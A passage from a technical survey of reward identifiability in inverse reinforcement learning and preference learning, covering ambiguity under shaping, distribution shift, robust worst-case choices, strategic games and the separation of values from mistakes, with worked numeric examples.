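| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states, rewards on unreachable steps | Yes | Yes |
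| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards on impossible steps | Yes | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of possible fragments | Depends on the environment | Not always | Not always |
| Error-free comparisons of all conceivable trajectories, γ at least 0.5 | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states, positive scaling | Yes | Yes |

### Two sources that can fall short

Optimal demonstrators show which policies are best but usually not how the others rank. Someone who always takes the long road doesn't show whether the coastal road is worth 6 or −1,000. If training then fails to discover the long road, a system that has learned 6 when the true value is −1,000 may choose the coastal road over the short one, with terrible results. A Boltzmann-rational traveller's choices would distinguish the two values, because such a traveller would take the coastal road on about 21 per cent of trips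 if it were worth 6 and practically never if it were worth −1,000.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in every environment except those with a single state and two actions, where knowing the better action is enough to rank all policies. They expect the disagreement to usually be large, since rewards with the same best policies can have "wildly different policy orderings".

Comparisons without mistakes show which of two trajectories is better but not by how much, and when outcomes depend on chance, the size of the difference can decide which action is best. Suppose the traveller at S can take the short road, worth 5, or board a ferry, which gives no reward in itself. Half the time the ferry reaches an island, from which the last step to G is worth 12. The other half it turns back and the journey ends with a reward of 0. A successful crossing returns 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the ferry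 averages 5.4 and is the better choice. If the last step were worth only 8, a successful crossing would return 7.2, still more than the short road, but the ferry would average 3.6 and the short road would be the better choice.

A person who never makes mistakes ranks a successful crossing first, the short road second and a failed crossing last in both cases, so these comparisons cannot show whether to board the ferry, however many are collected. But someone who makes Boltzmann-style mistakes would choose the successful crossing over the short road 99.7 per cent of the time in the first case and 90 per cent in the second.

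One way round this that doesn't rely on mistakes is to have the person choose between the short road and a gamble with an even chance of each ferry outcome. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices between all such gambles determine the reward up to positive scaling, changes on unreachable steps, and potential shaping with equal Φ at the starting states. This is enough to fix the policy order.

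Another way is to widen the set of trajectories. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate consider comparisons of all sequences of states and actions, including those the environment does not allow. They prove that if two rewards rank all these sequences alike and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, the returns under one are a positive multiple of the returns under the other, plus a constant. Error-free comparisons of these sequences are then enough to determine the policy order.

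The theorem works because parts of trajectories can be used to measure the value of other parts. In a hypothetical journey where the traveller takes the short road, ends up back at S, and takes it again, the return is 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. This is less than a successful crossing worth 10.8 but more than one worth 7.2, so a single comparison separates the two cases. Longer and more varied sequences allow finer measurements. Some environments already contain sequences that can be used this way. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, worth 1 and 1 + γ, in which taking the second action once is exactly as good as taking the first twice, so anyone who reports this tie reveals the ratio of the two rewards.

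Skalse and Abate proved the theorem to answer a different question, whether a risk-averse attitude to returns can be expressed as an ordinary reward function. The theorem shows that the standard forms of risk aversion cannot. The same rigidity is helpful for reward learning.

The requirement on γ is mild, since most applications use 0.9 or more. The requirement to compare impossible trajectories is much harder to meet, because people usually compare recordings of what a system has actually done. Skalse and Abate note that their result can fail when only possible trajectories count. In a tree-shaped environment, where the agent never returns to an earlier state, very different returns can produce the same ranking, as in the ferry example. The theorem therefore narrows the exception for error-free comparisons but does not remove it.

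### What the guarantee depends on

The reassuring conclusion needs four assumptions:

- The environment stays the same. Under different dynamics or a different discount, rewards that agreed before can disagree about the best policy, as Skalse and Abate also prove.
- The data are unlimited. With limited data the observer has only estimates of the error rates, and rewards with different policy orders may fit them about equally well.
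- The behaviour model is correct. If people's mistakes follow another pattern, the observer will infer the wrong differences in value from them.
- The data cover every relevant situation. An observer cannot tell how bad a detour would be if the demonstrator never takes it and the behaviour model allows for that.

Boltzmann-rational demonstrators take every action with some probability, but their demonstrations are guaranteed to cover every action only if the data is unlimited. At β = 1, an action whose return is 20 below the best comes up about once in 485 million choices. Noisy comparisons have a similar problem. A hundred answers without a mistake fit a difference in return of 10 about as well as a difference of 20, so when the differences are large, a realistic set of noisy comparisons may be no more informative than an error-free one.

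Results for limited data are better when the reward has a simple form. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers rewards that are weighted sums of known features and proves that the squared error in the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Four times as many demonstrations should therefore halve the error, even if they cover some states poorly. But this measure of error puts little emphasis on differences that barely affect the demonstrator's behaviour, so the result is less reassuring about rare actions.

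Part of the third assumption is that the person's preferences can be written as a reward function. Skalse and Abate show that many preferences cannot. For example, someone may want to reach a minimum level of safety and, once that is secure, care only about income. Except in degenerate cases, no single reward function ranks policies this way, even in a fixed environment.

A fixed environment helps reward functions express preferences about what is possible. Skalse and Abate give the example of instructing an agent to always be able to return to its starting state. In any one environment, an ordinary reward function can rank policies exactly as this instruction does, for instance by penalising entry to states with no way back. No single reward function can do this in every environment, because the dynamics determine which states have a way back.

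## The view that deployment always differs enough for ambiguity to matter

The main reason to learn a reward is that it should let a system work out what to do in a new environment, since a copied policy suits only the place where the demonstrator acted. Guarantees for a fixed environment don't cover this use. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a system that will drive on city streets. The economists who simulated changes to Danish car taxes faced the same problem. Cao and colleagues cite a 1976 warning by the economist Robert Lucas that people change their decision rules when a new government policy changes their circumstances.

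The strong version of this view claims that deployment always differs from training, and that the difference is always enough to make rewards disagree even if they agreed in training. No simulator reproduces the world exactly, and people behave differently once a new system is among them. The first claim is therefore hard to dispute, but the second needs an argument.

### When the odds change

Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. The true rewards are 0 for X and 2 for Y, but a learner has inferred 10 and −8. Both pairs average 1, so under both rewards the action beats an alternative worth 0.5. In deployment, X becomes 90 per cent likely. The action's true value is now 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, less than the alternative, but under the learned reward it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 8.2. The agent therefore takes the worse action and loses 0.3 on average each time.

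The two rewards differ only by next-state redistribution, so no number of demonstrations under the old odds could have exposed the mistake. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how large such a mistake can be. Let τ₁ be the transition dynamics in training and τ₂ those in deployment, and choose any number L(s, a) for each state and action. Then some reward R₂ differs from the true reward only by redistribution under τ₁, and satisfies

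E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = L(s, a) under τ₂, wherever τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

The proof solves two equations for each action whose odds have changed. With x and y as the rewards for X and Y, the example gives

0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.9x + 0.1y = L.

The first equation keeps the fit to the training data, and the second sets the value in deployment to L. The equations have a solution for every L because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. For L = 1,000, the solution is x = 1,249.75 and y = −1,247.75.

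The theorem applies to any data source that redistribution leaves unchanged, including optimal, Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrations. It does not apply to noisy comparisons of outcomes, which would rule out 10 and −8 in the same way that they reveal a strong aversion to ditches. RLHF can therefore avoid this particular ambiguity if people have compared the outcomes that matter.

Skalse and Abate strengthen the result. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, chosen so that the distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below. If the dynamics change at all, even in a single state, the feasible set contains rewards that are the maximum distance of 1 apart in the new environment, whatever policy the observer saw in the old one.

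They illustrate this with a grid whose edges wrap around. In training the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to move right ends up to the right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other moves slip in the same way. One possible reward gives 1 for landing anywhere to the right and −1 for landing anywhere to the left. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both rewards, trying to move right earns 1 on average, left −1, and up or down 0. On a dry floor, where every move goes where the agent intends, an agent maximizing the first reward moves right and one maximizing the second moves left.

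### Rewards that ignore where an action leads

One objection is that this argument requires rewards to depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that next-state redistribution vanishes if rewards depend only on the state and the action, as they do in much of the earlier work.

But the restriction only helps if the true reward satisfies it. Otherwise, it replaces an ambiguous reward with a definite but wrong one. Skalse and colleagues point out that the restriction amounts to assuming that the demonstrator does not care which outcome an action has. In the example above, a learner with this restriction would give the action a reward of 1, the average under the old odds. It would keep that reward when X became 90 per cent likely, and so would still choose the action over the alternative worth 0.5.

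Even where the restriction is true, it usually allows some potential shaping, and in a deterministic environment it allows all of it. The two-road example is deterministic, and shaping with Φ(M) = 10 changed the rewards for the long road's two legs from 0 and 8 to 9 and −2. Suppose that in deployment the journey ends at M. The long road is now worth 0 under the original reward, but an agent with the shaped reward still gets 9 for reaching M and never receives the −2 for the onward leg. It therefore goes to M instead of taking the short road, which is worth 5.

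This is consistent with the proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping never changes the optimal policies, because their proof requires Φ to be zero wherever a journey ends. No journey ended at M in training, so Φ(M) could be anything, and the learner could not have inferred from training that it would later have to be zero. When a journey does end at M, the traveller keeps the shaping reward for arriving there, because no later step subtracts it.

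A change in the discount factor can also stop the shaping terms from cancelling, as it did for the impatient traveller. If the learner assumes γ₁ and the deployed agent uses γ₂, the long road's return under the shaped reward is off by (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(M). Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor, however small, again leaves rewards at the maximum distance, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

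### New places, new abilities and the agent's own choices

So far the states have stayed the same and only the odds, endings or discount have changed. But in some deployments the system reaches states that were unreachable in training. Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible in such cases, because the learned reward in those states comes mostly from the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies rather than the data.

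Greater capability is a different kind of shift, and it is dangerous when it gives the agent options the demonstrator did not have. If the agent only makes fewer mistakes than the demonstrator, the fixed-environment results still apply. But suppose travellers could never go back from M to S, and the deployed agent can. The true reward for going back is 0, and a learner with no data might well assume 0 too. Combined with the shaped reward of 9 for reaching M, this makes it attractive to go back and forth for ever. The learned return from doing so is 9 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 47, while the true return is 0. A reward of −10 for going back would have cancelled the gain, but the learner had no evidence for it.

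A shift can occur even when the environment and the available actions stay the same. A learner fits its reward to the steps in its data, but an agent that optimises this reward takes those steps in different proportions. Suppose travellers take a forest track from S to G once in 10,000 trips, and the track's true reward is 0. A learner that values the track at 10 but gets everything else right has an average error of only 0.001 per trip. An agent that optimises the learned reward takes the track every time and has a regret of 7.2.

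More generally, if an option makes up a share p of the data, an average error of ε can hide an error as large as ε/p on that option. The agent will choose the track over the long road only if the learner overrates the track by more than 7.2. When one traveller in 10,000 takes the track, an average error below 7.2 / 10,000 = 0.00072 rules this mistake out. If one in a million took it, the error would have to be below 0.0000072. For a given set of data, a low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but no single threshold is low enough for all data.

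Some of this is estimation error, which disappears with unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. When the demonstrator never takes the track, p is zero and the error comes from ambiguity instead. Better planning makes both problems worse, because a stronger optimiser is more likely to find the option the learner has overrated.

### Small shifts and bounded rewards

Skalse and Abate's results hold for arbitrarily small shifts, but in the examples a small shift does damage only if the learned reward is extreme. If X's probability rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the action is worth 0.98. A learner would reject it for the alternative worth 0.5 only if its learned reward was below −24 for X and above 26 for Y.

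The same is true of shaping. Suppose the long road sometimes fails, so that the journey ends before M with no further reward. The table compares the true return with the returns under two shaped rewards, both of which fit the training data perfectly. The short road is still worth 5.

| Chance that the long road fails | True return | Learned return, Φ(M) = −10 | Learned return, Φ(M) = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
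| 0% | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 1% | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| 15% | 6.1 | 4.8 | −7.4 |

With Φ(M) = −10, the agent chooses correctly until the road fails about 14 per cent of the time, but with Φ(M) = −100, it wrongly switches to the short road when the failure rate is little more than 2 per cent. Someone who could rule out such large rewards in advance could therefore tolerate a larger shift.

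Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a theorem for MCE-style demonstrators whose rewards depend on state and action. Each environment has its own set of changes to the reward that behaviour cannot reveal, and these sets are like planes in the space of all rewards. Let θ be the largest angle between the planes for training and deployment, and D the greatest distance between any two rewards under consideration. If the learned reward fits the demonstrator exactly, the loss in deployment is at most

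2D² sin²θ / η,

where η is a constant that depends on the behaviour model. Halving sin θ cuts the bound to a quarter. An imperfect fit sets a floor below which the bound cannot fall.

The theorem is compatible with Skalse and Abate's. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size and ask whether the feasible set contains very different ones, whereas Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of rewards and ask how much an agent could lose. The bound's usefulness depends on θ, which is hard to judge by inspection. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's only general estimate is that sin θ is at most γ / (1 − γ) × √(n/k) times the difference between the two sets of dynamics, for n states and k actions. With 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 45. Because a sine cannot exceed 1, the estimate is informative only if the dynamics differ by less than about 0.02.

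### Learning from more than one environment

A designer who expects a shift can also collect data that narrow the ambiguity beforehand. Cao and colleagues found that behaviour under two discounts, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. Their argument counts equations. Behaviour in one environment determines the reward once the value of every state is known. With n states and k actions, two environments leave 2n state values unknown, but both must imply the same reward, which gives one equation for each state and action, or nk in total. If actions have varied enough effects, these equations determine everything except a constant. If the equations have no solution, the two sets of demonstrations do not come from the same reward.

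They find another source of variation in deadlines. As the end of a task approaches, an agent has less future to consider, so changes in its behaviour help to separate immediate rewards from later ones. If the observer knows the reward for the task's final state, and the agent can reach and combine the states in enough ways, this behaviour also identifies the reward up to a constant.

These results assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policy can become large errors in the reward if the equations are nearly redundant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, where the demonstrator prefers the second. In one training environment the actions have no effect, and in the other they have a very slight effect in one state. The two environments differ enough to satisfy the usual condition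 for identifying the reward, but the opposite of the true reward fits the demonstrator's behavior in both almost perfectly, because the demonstrator has almost no influence over which state it ends up in. In a third environment, where actions matter, an agent with the reversed reward goes to the state the demonstrator wanted to avoid.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if two environments differ by a large enough angle, a reward that fits both demonstrators closely will work under any dynamics. For MCE demonstrators, however, the guarantee requires a very close fit, because the bound on the loss is the error in fit multiplied by a constant that grows exponentially with 1 / (1 − γ). With 4 actions, γ = 0.9, rewards no larger than 1 and an entropy weight of 1, that constant is above 10¹⁵. They stress that this is a worst case and may be far from what is needed in practice. In their experiment,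 they learned a reward from agents on a grid with north and east winds, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. They then tested it under a south wind and on a windless grid with the actions relabelled. The reward transferred better when the training winds were stronger, which made their effects differ more.

Choosing the environments well also helps. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where to watch the demonstrator next. The learner first tries every available environment, then picks the one it expects to give the most information about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the initial round needed 20 demonstrations to match what a learner that took the mazes in turn achieved with 100. This version often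 picked mazes with no route to any goal. A demonstrator who wanders aimlessly in such a maze shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same, which a demonstrator heading for a goal would not reveal.

Villin and colleagues also prove a limit to this approach. Their bound on the loss in an unfamiliar environment has one part that shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and another that more demonstrations in the training environments do not reduce. The second part depends on aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the training environments.

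Hao and colleagues give regret bounds for transfer to an environment with different dynamics, a different discount or a less noisy agent. They need data on how the deployment environment responds to actions, which may be available for a hospital simulator but not for an open-ended assistant. They also use a normalisation to choose one of the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, as economists do with anchor actions, so the bounds limit losses under that reward, which may not be the one people have. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, similarly pick one reward with a least-squares rule, and say that this does not remove the underlying ambiguity.

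All these bounds are for rewards that depend only on state and action. If people care about outcomes, each additional outcome of an action adds an unknown. An observer who already knew the alternative's value could recover the 0 and 2 for X and Y by seeing choices at both 50 and 90 per cent odds. For an action with 50 possible outcomes, the observer would need to see choices under 50 suitably different sets of odds.

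### Whether "always" is justified

For demonstrations and outcome-dependent rewards, it is a theorem that any change in the dynamics removes the guarantee of an optimal policy, so in that sense ambiguity always matters. A deployed system may still do no worse, because the theorem establishes only that some reward in the feasible set leads to a suboptimal policy, and the one the learner ends up with may be harmless.

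Some changes do no harm. Villin and colleagues generated groups of environments with different dynamics in which behaviour reveals exactly the same part of the reward. Rewards that depend on state and action transferred perfectly within such a group, and choosing environments carefully brought no benefit.

In an experiment where the environments differed in what they revealed about the reward, ambiguity led to larger losses. Each method was given 100 demonstrations and tested on 1,000 unfamiliar environments. A reward learned in a single environment had a worst-case loss of 0.18, compared with 0.03 for one learned in several environments chosen by the learner. Copying the demonstrator's actions from a single environment gave a worst-case loss of 0.15, so the reward learned in one environment did worse than copied behaviour, even though learned rewards are supposed to transfer better. The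 experiment used small artificial environments with 20 states, so it cannot show how often larger systems would meet such shifts.

The evidence therefore supports at most the claim that deployment often differs enough for ambiguity to matter. The case is strongest for systems that gain options their demonstrators never had, since neither a small angle between environments nor more demonstrations would help in those cases. It is weakest for systems whose designers know roughly how conditions will vary, can bound the rewards, and have watched people act under a similar range of conditions.

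## The view that only the decision-relevant part of a reward must be identified

A designer who knows what a learned reward will be used for can leave parts of the true reward unidentified, as long as those parts would have little or no effect on the system's decisions in that use. People who take this view accept that rewards are ambiguous and that deployment may differ from training. They ask how much reward could be lost because of the ambiguity, and which choice would limit that loss.

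### Imitation without identification

Imitation is the extreme case, because a machine that matches a demonstrator's feature totals μ does not need to know the feature weights θ. Abbeel and Ng also show that a near match is nearly as good. As long as θ has length at most 1,

|J(machine) − J(demonstrator)| = |θ · (μ(machine) − μ(demonstrator))| ≤ ‖μ(machine) − μ(demonstrator)‖.

If the two lists of totals are 0.1 apart, the returns differ by at most 0.1 for every such θ at once.

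The algorithm finds a matching policy by guessing rewards that do not have to be right:

1. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.
3. Stop when no weights give the demonstrator a margin above ε.

Some random mixture of the listed policies then has feature totals within ε of the demonstrator's. The numbers of rounds and demonstrations needed both grow only slightly faster than the number of features.

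Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from courteous driving to hitting as many cars as possible, and the algorithm reproduced every style. The weights it used were a less reliable guide to the driver's goals. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The algorithm's weights for this style were −0.28 on the left lane and −0.51 on the right, although nothing in the style favoured left over right.

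The guarantee depends on somebody listing the features the demonstrator cares about. If any are missing, the machine may fall short by an amount proportional to the largest omitted contribution to the reward.

Lazzati and Metelli point out that algorithms of this kind can be read as choosing the policy whose shortfall against the demonstrator is smallest under the least favourable reward. The set of possible rewards is enormous, since it contains every weighted sum of the features, but the worst shortfall can still be zero, because a perfect copy of the demonstrator has no shortfall under any of them. The size of a feasible set is therefore a poor measure of the harm that ambiguity about the reward can cause.

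### Choosing for the worst feasible reward

Lazzati and Metelli extend this reasoning to other uses of a reward. They describe each use by a set of options and a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad it is to choose option x if r is the true reward. For planning, the options are policies and the loss is regret, possibly under new dynamics or within a budget. For estimating how much better one journey is than another, the options are numbers and the loss is the error in the estimate.

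Most existing methods take some reward from the feasible set, often whichever one the optimiser happens to reach, and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli object that nothing guarantees a good result, and that these methods give no estimate of how bad the result might be. They propose instead to choose

x* = the option x with the smallest value of max L(r, x),

where the maximum runs over all rewards r in the feasible set. The loss that remains in the worst case is what they call the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. If it is too high, the designer has to collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee.

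Suppose a traveller has always taken a mountain railway that is both scenic and fast, and it closes. Two rewards fit the past trips equally well, one for scenery and one for speed. A system has to book one of three replacement routes.

| Policy | Return if scenery matters | Return if speed matters | Loss if scenery matters | Loss if speed matters | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mountain coach | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
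| B: motorway express | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C: coastal train | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A system that adopts either feasible reward will book A or B, because C is best under neither, and risks losing 10. Tossing a coin between A and B loses 5 on average. The robust choice is C, which never loses more than 3. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that the best reward to plan with may lie outside the feasible set, and they know of no earlier work that looked for it there.

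This standard is more lenient than the sufficiency condition of Skalse and colleagues, which fails whenever two feasible rewards have different best choices. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which one reward assigns two actions values of 1 and 0, and another assigns them 1 − Δ and 1. The best action differs, but always taking the first loses at most Δ. They suggest that mixing the two actions equally would do better, but this is a slip, because an equal mixture loses 0.5 if the first reward is true. With Δ = 0.1, the best mixture takes the second action one time in eleven and loses at most about 0.09.

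The approach also deals with the zero reward, which fits any optimal demonstrator. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so a system that happened to pick it might choose a terrible policy. In the same environment, the robust choice is to do what the demonstrator did, because the worst-case loss is then zero.

The benefit of the robust choice depends on the loss. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do, the robust choice can at best halve the worst-case loss of an arbitrary feasible choice. Regret has neither property, so the robust choice can reduce worst-case regret by more than half, as in the railway example.

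Minimising the worst-case regret is an old idea. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied it to users who can give only rough bounds on their rewards, and used it to decide which bounds were worth tightening. They prefer it to the more common rule of maximising the worst-case return. Suppose one journey returns 20 under one feasible reward and 0 under another, while a second journey returns 1 under both. Minimising the worst-case regret selects the first journey, because its regret is at most 1, while the second's could be 19. Maximising the worst-case return selects the second journey, because it returns at least 1 while the first could return 0.

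### One data set, several uses

The two-road example shows how much uninformativeness depends on what the reward is used for. If β is known to be 1, the traveller who takes the long road 90 per cent of the time reveals that y + 0.9z − x = 2.2, where x is the reward on the short road and y and z are the rewards on the two legs of the long one. Suppose the designer also knows that every reward lies between −10 and 10, or, more cautiously, between −100 and 100.

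| Use | Robust choice | Worst loss, rewards within ±10 | Worst loss, rewards within ±100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a road on the same map | The long road | 0 | 0 |
| Choose a road when the journey ends at M | A random mixture of both | 4.2 | 45 |
| Predict the best return the traveller can expect | 2.2 | 10 | 100 |

In the middle row the choice is between y and x, and the data show only that y − x = 2.2 − 0.9z. If rewards lie within ±10, going to M could be better by up to 11.2 or worse by up to 6.8. The robust policy goes to M on 62 per cent of trips. With the wider bounds it goes there on 51 per cent, almost the same as with no data.

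### An algorithm for comparing policies

No single algorithm can find the robust choice for every use, so Lazzati and Metelli designed Rob-ReL specifically to estimate how much more someone values policy π₁ than policy π₂. It accepts demonstrations by people who are at most a known amount worse than optimal, as well as error-free comparisons of trajectories and of whole policies, such as a judgement about which of two drivers is better. The feedback may come from several environments.

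Rob-ReL searches the feasible set for the largest value M and the smallest value m of J(π₁) − J(π₂). Both searches are convex problems, so they can be solved efficiently. The robust answer is the midpoint (M + m)/2, and its worst error is (M − m)/2. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the policies and the dynamics from samples. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the error of its answer exceeds the uninformativeness by at most ε, and its estimate of the uninformativeness is also within ε. The data and computing time required grow polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/ε. The proof assumes that at least one reward satisfies every piece of feedback by some margin.

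One example of Rob-ReL uses a simulated person, Alice, who values three kinds of object on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm estimates how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true value is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible values ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimated 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

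The method worked as intended in the experiment, but six pieces of feedback were not enough to establish even which policy Alice preferred, because the range includes zero. An ordinary method would have given a definite answer without revealing this uncertainty. Lazzati and Metelli used the exact policies and dynamics, so the experiment did not test how well the algorithm works when they are estimated.

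### When the worst case is too cautious

A large feasible set can make the robust choice useless. Suppose a thousand rewards fit the data, and a proposed action is worth 10 under 999 of them and −30 under the last. Doing nothing is worth 0. The system will do nothing, because acting could lose 30 and inaction at most 10. It therefore gives up 10 under 999 of the rewards. The rule uses no probabilities, so the system makes this choice even if the last reward is far-fetched.

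Lazzati and Metelli themselves say in a second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), that worst-case methods may be "overly conservative". They add that the robust policy is generally hard to compute, and that under new dynamics the worst loss is infinite for every policy unless the designer bounds the rewards. The answer then depends heavily on that bound, which does not come from the data, as the two-road table shows.

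Their alternative is to minimise the average loss. Returns are linear in the reward, so this means planning with the average of the feasible rewards, which they call the centroid. Choosing the weights for this average is difficult. They prove that giving equal weight to every reward in a box can make some demonstrated policies more likely than others before any data arrive, so they reshape the box to give every policy the same weight. For an optimal demonstrator, the centroid is then 1 for each demonstrated action and 0 for the alternatives in the states the demonstrator visited. For an MCE demonstrator, it is the logarithm of each action's probability.

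That logarithm only reflects what the traveller did, so it works in the original environment but transfers badly to others. If the journey now ends at M, the road to M still scores −0.1 and the short road −2.3. The system therefore goes to M, where the original traveller gets 0, although the short road would have given 5. In the paper's simulations, which reversed the direction controls, the agents likewise tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions wherever they could. Averaging avoids paralysis, but without other information about the person, it leads the system to do something close to copying them.

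### Rewards that are good enough for a game

It is harder to say which part of a reward matters when other people react to the decision. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi study games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Their main example is a ranger service that plans patrols against poachers. The service wants to know the poachers' reward only to choose good patrols, so a learned reward is good enough if the best patrol against poachers with that reward is also nearly the best against the real poachers. Bergerault and colleagues call this standard "strategic identifiability".

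Watching poachers respond to one fixed patrol may not reveal the part of their reward that rangers need to know to choose a good patrol. Suppose rangers spend half their time in the north and half in the south. Hunting in the south is worth 0 to any poacher. To a fearful poacher, hunting in the north is worth 4 when the rangers are away and −2 when they are there. To a fearless one, it is worth 1 regardless. Hunting in the north is therefore worth 1 on average to both, so with Boltzmann-style choices at β = 1, both hunt there 73 per cent of the time. If the rangers move north permanently, the fearful poacher's share drops to 12 per cent and the fearless one's doesn't change. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no number of observations can guarantee a good decision if the leader (here, the rangers) keeps to one strategy, whichever strategy that is.

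To address this, they vary the leader's strategy on purpose. After a warm-up phase, their algorithm repeatedly picks the strategy for which the follower's response should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the follower's reward. The leader's loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K further observations, so four times as many observations halve it. They prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. In tests on a realistic anti-poaching benchmark, the algorithm roughly matched or beat all the alternatives, including some that had the advantage of observing equilibrium play.

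The result supports the view that a system can aim for good decisions rather than the true reward, but it assumes favourable conditions. The leader knows its own reward, the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and each round is a single simultaneous choice with no later consequences. The warm-up that the proof requires also grows exponentially with how sharply the follower responds to rewards.

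### Uses that nobody knows in advance

The main objection to this approach is that the designers of a general-purpose assistant, unlike a ranger service, do not know what they will need the reward for. The assistant may have to plan a journey today and advise on a career tomorrow, so the decision-relevant part of the reward includes whatever matters to any task it might meet. The wider the range of possible tasks, the closer that part comes to being the whole reward.

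When a reward is a weighted sum of features, the choice between two policies depends only on θ · (μ₁ − μ₂), where θ is the vector of weights and μ₁ and μ₂ are the policies' feature totals. If two routes differ in time and cost but pass through the same scenery, the system can ignore the weight on scenery. Each new task may add a difference in a new direction, which requires the system to know more about the weights. Once the differences span all the features, the system needs every weight, up to a common scale.

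*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also proves that feedback from one environment can identify a reward only along the feature differences that trajectories there can produce. Any ambiguity in other directions persists even with unlimited ideal feedback. In one example, two grids have the same features but different layouts. Teaching in one grid yields a reward that works in both, while teaching in the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. A designer can look for environments that cover the range of tasks, but can't check that they do without knowing what that range is.

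In the most demanding case, an assistant might need the right policy in every possible environment. Data from one environment cannot guarantee this if the dynamics or the discount may change, although Skalse and Abate note that a new starting state causes no difficulty. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh's theorem implies that the assistant would need to identify the whole reward, up to scale and an added constant.

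Lazzati and Metelli allow for unknown uses by having the designer choose a reward that minimises the worst error over a class of uses, for example over the returns of all possible trajectories. But a guarantee for the class can be no better than the guarantee for its least favourable use. In the two-road example, a system that only has to choose a road on the old map has a worst-case loss of 0, but one that must also predict returns can be wrong by 10.

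One reply is that most systems do not need such generality. Lazzati and Metelli say that designers know the intended use of a reward "almost always". This is plausible for the applications they have in mind, such as training a robot for a set task, but much less plausible for an assistant that takes requests from the public. Designers can still restrict an assistant to known tasks, which helps most if they limit the actions it can take and not just the task it is assigned. A booking system that can only pick one of three tickets needs only two differences in value, however complicated the traveller's preferences are. If the same system can also spend money and send messages to get the best ticket, its decisions depend on far more of what the traveller cares about.

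The other reply is that a system can learn again for each task instead of keeping a general-purpose reward. Each round of learning needs to settle only one decision. This works where feedback is easy to get and mistakes are reversible, because somebody has to supply new data every time and notice when a familiar-looking request is a new task. It also gives up transfer to new situations, which was the main reason for learning a reward. If there are no demonstrations of the new task, the designer can ask people for other information or accept a larger worst-case loss.

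Assuming more about the demonstrator can also make the worst loss look smaller. Suppose a traveller takes the long road out of habit, although the short road is better by 1. An observer who allows for a shortfall of up to 1 keeps the true reward in the feasible set and calculates that recommending the long road could lose as much as 1. An observer who assumes that the traveller is optimal gets a smaller feasible set and a worst loss of 0, but that set excludes the true reward, and every trip on the long road still loses 1. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this trade-off. Uninformativeness measures the loss that ambiguity can cause if the behaviour model is right, and it can't be used to detect when the model is wrong.

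## The view that separating values from mistakes is the real obstacle

Some researchers think the hardest part of the problem is finding the right behaviour model, which most theorems about ambiguity take as given. In their view, an observer could know what a person would do in every situation and still not know what the person wants, because the behaviour doesn't show which actions are mistakes.

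### When there is nothing left to observe

Christiano made this case in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Suppose an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer then only has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version because real observers have far less information and computing power, but he considers even this version wide open.

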